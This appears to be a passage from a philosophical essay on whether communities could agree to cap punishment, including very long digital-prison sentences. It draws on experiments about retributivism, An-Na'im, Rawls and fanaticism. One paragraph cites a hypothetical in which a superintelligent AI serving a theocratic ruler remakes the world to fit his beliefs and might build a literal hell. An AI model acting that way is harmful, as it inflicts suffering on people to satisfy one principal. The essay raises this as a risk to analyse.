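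These experiments suggest that neighbours who want a cap should argue about desert. Carlsmith and colleagues mention earlier research in which supporters of the death penalty said it deters murder but did not change their minds when shown evidence that it does not. Evidence that 1,000-year sentences fail to deter might have as little effect on a retributivist community.

The experiments show that people give worse crimes longer sentences, but not what they think the maximum punishment should be. They also give a reason to doubt people's general statements about punishment. In *On Justifying Punishment*, Carlsmith (2008) found in nationally representative samples that people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected the results of those laws. Support for hell might likewise weaken when people have to send a particular person there, though nobody seems to have tested this.

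Beliefs about desert can also lead people towards cruelty. An experiment described by Nieman Watchdog found that people's willingness to have a prisoner tortured depended on the wrongs he had committed, not on how useful his information was likely to be. People who defend torture as a way to gather intelligence may therefore be punishing without realising it. A retributivist community might keep its ban on cruel punishment but allow the same cruelty in interrogation.

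### Whether suffering satisfies people

Michael Moore's retributivism depends on what people judge to be just, so researchers can test part of it. In *Does suffering suffice?*, Bauer and Poama (2020) adapted the case of the rapist who no longer endangers anyone. They told 881 people about a man who beat and raped a woman and then suffered a head injury that made another attack practically impossible. His ten-year sentence would not deter anybody else. Participants then read one of six accounts of his time in prison and rated, from 0 to 10, how fully justice had been done.

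| How he felt on most days in prison | No attempt to make amends | Apologised and offered to help victims |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 4.93 | 6.27 |
| Neither happy nor unhappy | 5.43 | 6.49 |
| Very unhappy | 5.61 | 6.72 |

Making amends raised the ratings by 1.17 points on average, about twice the 0.56 points added when the prisoner was very unhappy rather than very happy. A happy prisoner who apologised satisfied people's sense of justice better than a very unhappy one who did not.

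Bauer and Poama also asked what punishment is for, and the answers depended heavily on how they asked. Only 12% of respondents mentioned suffering when they answered in their own words. When respondents ranked five aims, 34% put deterrence first, 27% reform, and 24% giving offenders what they deserve. But when they rated on a scale whether criminals deserve to suffer even if nobody benefits, 70% chose a number in the upper half. Bauer and Poama suspect that some of those people were thinking of offenders whose punishment was already justified on other grounds.

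Bauer and Poama conclude that most people do not hold Moore's view and that the evidence on whether suffering is enough for justice is mixed. The experiment seems a little unfair to Moore on the second point, because he claims that desert is a sufficient reason to punish and can accept that an apology makes the outcome better still. Bauer and Poama reply that settling for much less justice than is available is unjust. That is a good reason to encourage apologies, but it does not show that suffering without an apology is pointless.

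They also suggest that if people do not think wrongdoers must suffer, desert is unlikely to limit punishment either. This does not follow, since negative retributivists accept that desert limits punishment without believing that wrongdoers must suffer.

Bauer and Poama found that the prisoner's unhappiness added little, which is the important result for a cap. If people mostly want an offender to understand the crime and try to make up for it, an extra 970 years gives them little of what they want. Bauer and Poama cite similar laboratory findings by Funk, in which punishers felt that justice had been done only when the wrongdoer showed remorse. But they also mention experiments in which many people paid to punish a cheat in secret, when the punishment could send no message. Nobody in their study read about a prisoner in agony or a sentence longer than ten years, so the results cannot show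 where people would set a cap.

Moore may be less willing to accept a cap than these participants. Bauer and Poama quote his response to the case of Richard Herrin, who murdered his girlfriend as she slept. Moore writes that if he had done it, no suffering he can think of would be more than he deserved. Taken literally, this sets no limit on the punishment for one murder. But it describes how guilty he would feel, and overwhelming guilt is a poor measure of the right sentence. A remorseful murderer might feel unable to complain about any punishment, and his judges could still be wrong to impose it.

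### Arguing from inside a tradition

Surveys and experiments cannot establish what a community's own principles require. Someone has to argue for that, and it matters who does. The Sudanese legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im discusses this problem in the opening chapter of *Human Rights in Cross-Cultural Perspectives*. International treaties ban cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment, but cultures disagree about which punishments those are. An-Na'im's hardest case is the Quranic penalty of cutting off a thief's hand. Muslims who believe that God commanded it can hardly call it cruel. They may even think it merciful, because a thief punished this way in this life escapes something far worse in the next.

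An-Na'im puts more hope in debate among Muslims, supported by dialogue between cultures, and does not think outsiders can settle the matter by declaring amputation cruel. Baderin (2022) discusses this approach as a philosophy of cross-cultural universality. An-Na'im doubts that either debate or dialogue will persuade Muslims to abolish the penalty in principle. But Muslims can argue, on Islamic grounds, that a state may not use it until it has secured social justice and a decent living for everyone. Since no state is likely to do that soon, the argument would stop amputations without anyone having to say that scripture is wrong.

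The belief that earthly punishment replaces hell could lead a community to reject a cap. A thousand years in a digital prison is short compared with eternity, so the community might think it was doing murderers a favour. But in the tradition An-Na'im describes, God has already fixed the penalty that spares the thief from hell. If losing a hand is enough, believers have no reason to add centuries of imprisonment.

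An-Na'im was writing as a Muslim. The philosopher John Rawls considered what people outside a tradition may properly say to those inside it. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he describes "reasoning from conjecture", in which people argue from what they take to be someone else's basic beliefs, without sharing them, to show that those beliefs allow a reasonable political arrangement. Rawls had constitutional democracy in mind, and he cites An-Na'im's work as an example of how a Muslim could support it for Islamic reasons. A cap on punishment asks for much less. Neighbours could put the case to an eye-for-an-eye community in four steps:

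1. We want this cap because we think that all suffering is bad. We know you disagree.
2. You believe that a murderer should suffer as much as the victim lost, and no more.
3. By your own measure, 1,000 years in prison is worse than one murder.
4. So your principles already forbid that sentence, and the cap would take away nothing that you consider just.

The opening statement is there because Rawls insists on sincerity, which requires people who argue from premises they do not hold to say so openly. The third step is the most likely to be wrong because it depends on how the community compares death with imprisonment, which the community knows better than its neighbours do.

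### Whether outsiders can be trusted

A community might accept every step of the argument for a cap and still suspect a trick. Its neighbours want less punishment regardless of the argument, and would presumably have looked for another one if this one had supported 1,000 years. Admitting this is honest, but they would still not be impartial. They could show good faith by also pointing out where the community's principles allow more punishment than they would like. For example, someone who murders many people may deserve a far longer sentence than someone who murders one. If they hid such cases, the community would have good reason to stop listening.

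Outsiders can also weaken a good argument by joining in. Reformers inside a community may already be arguing that long digital sentences break its own law, and their opponents can more easily call them foreign agents once foreigners say the same thing. Safi, in *Human Rights and Cultural Reform*, complains that people who judge the Middle East by absolute universal standards overlook how its cultures differ and change. He thinks Islamic reform is moving slowly towards an open and tolerant society on its own, and warns against using human rights to impose outside values. Neighbours might therefore do better to protect the reformers' freedom to speak than to make the argument for them. This helps little if the community has no reformers or has imprisoned them.

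Even a sincere agreement might not last. Rawls distinguished a truce, which holds only while neither side is strong enough to break it, from an agreement that each side supports for its own moral reasons. An argument from the community's principles is meant to produce the second kind, which is more durable because a community that believes a 1,000-year sentence is unjust will not start imposing it as soon as it is strong enough. But the agreement then depends on how the community interprets its principles, and jurists can change their interpretation, as Ibn al-Humam did when he narrowed the definition of mutilation. Writing the cap down as a definite rule would help, because a community that changed its mind would have to break the rule openly.

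### Whether reflection would moderate fanatics

All this assumes a community that can be persuaded by argument. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. Compared with other retributivists, they tend to think that more people deserve punishment and that those people deserve harsher punishment. They may also treat their values as sacred and so see any compromise as a betrayal. The essay cites research in which offering a bargain over sacred values backfired.

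The essay casts doubt on some philosophers' hope that people with terrible values would give them up if they knew more and thought more carefully. A fanatic who became more like the person he wished to be might become more devout and less willing to compromise. To change his mind, he might have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. In the essay's example, a theocratic ruler obtains a superintelligent AI that serves his wishes. Because the truth would be so painful to him, the AI might change the world to fit his beliefs instead of correcting them, and might even build the hell that his scriptures describe.

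This is a serious objection to relying on reflection, but the case for a cap doesn't depend on fanatics becoming moderate. They would only have to keep a rule they already have, and certainty can protect a limit just as it can protect a demand for punishment. Someone who is certain that God allows 40 lashes and no more will not give 41, however much he hates the offender, and it would be hard to persuade him otherwise.

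Hatred and the willingness to use any means threaten a cap more than certainty does. A fanatic may keep to the limit for a murderer of his own faith but decide that it never applied to heretics. ISIS found a way around a saying that reserves punishment by fire to God. A fanatic can easily satisfy a vague rule, such as one against punishing people more than they deserve, because he thinks his enemies deserve any punishment. A numerical limit leaves him less room. The essay adds that people find fanatics' threats more believable than their promises, so neighbours would probably want to inspect the prisons whatever the rule was.

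### Three ways to word a cap

The wording of a cap affects who could accept it. Neighbours might propose any of these:

- **A fixed number of subjective years:** nobody may serve more than, say, 40 subjective years for one murder, with lower figures for lesser crimes.
- **No more than the harm done:** nobody may lose more through punishment than the crime cost its victims.
- **A finite maximum for every offence:** each community sets its own maximum sentences, but every offence must have one and no sentence may be endless.

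| View | Fixed number of years | No more than the harm done | Finite maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert only limits punishment | Yes, since they have no duty to punish in full | Yes, if they measure desert by harm | Yes, if their ceiling is finite |
| An eye for an eye | Yes, if the number is high enough to equal the crime | Yes, because it is their own rule | Yes, because ordinary crimes do finite harm |
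| Deserved suffering is good | Only if the number is close to what they think is deserved | Yes, if they think desert never exceeds harm | Yes, if they think too much suffering is bad |
| Some wrongs deserve endless suffering | Only if they leave the rest to God | In words, but they may count the harm as infinite | Only if they leave endless punishment to God |

A fixed number is the easiest rule to check. A mind running a million times faster than a brain would reach 40 subjective years after about 21 minutes, so an inspector who knew the speed would need only a clock. A fixed number is also the only one of the three wordings sure to forbid the 1,000-year sentence in every community that signs. But for the same reason, it is the hardest to agree on. A negative retributivist can accept a low number, and would object only if preventing crime required more. A follower of Moore who thinks that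 murder deserves 60 years will think a cap of 40 omits 20 years of deserved punishment. A community that puts the figure at 700 will see the cap as a foreign value, and its own principles give it no reason to think otherwise.

A limit on years would need a second clause on prison conditions, to rule out amplified punishment. Communities could accept that clause for different reasons, such as dignity or Duff's view of punishment as communication.

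The harm rule covers both length and intensity, because it limits the prisoner's total loss. It is also the closest to what many retributivists already say. But few of them would accept it as worded, because someone who shoots at a victim and misses may have harmed nobody, and the rule would then forbid any punishment for attempted murder. Changing the wording to "harm done or risked" would fix this and match Lewis's formula.

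Even with that change, the harm rule forbids less than it seems to. It lets a court torture a torturer for as long as the victim suffered. It also lets each community decide how much harm a murder does, so a community that wanted 1,000-year sentences could say that a death is at least as bad as such a sentence. People who believe some wrongs are infinitely serious could accept the rule without changing any of their sentences. The rule works best within a community that has already settled how to measure harm, and worst as an agreement between communities that measure it differently.

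The finite maximum should be acceptable to the most people. It requires no agreement on a number or on a measure of harm. A negative retributivist with any finite ceiling can accept it, and so can anyone who shares Kagan's view that more suffering eventually becomes bad. It also fits religions in which hell ends, such as Hinduism and Buddhism, where sinners suffer in Naraka only until they have exhausted their bad karma. Answers to the survey's question about duration suggest that this wording could win a majority even in the countries where support for hell was highest. However, it would also allow agony for millions of years.

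Communities that think their courts should impose infinite punishments could not accept a finite maximum. Edwards and Aquinas could, because they left such punishments to God. People who think the guilty should suffer as much as possible could not accept a maximum either. They do not accept the ban on excessive punishment, so their own principles give them no reason to accept a cap.

The finite maximum has this wide appeal, but in the standard case it forbids only unending sentences. A community could set its maximum for murder at 1,000 years, or at a billion. But it would have to publish that figure before anyone stood trial, alongside its figures for robbery and theft. Its members could then ask why murder deserves 500 times the punishment for burglary when their grandparents thought 20 times was enough.
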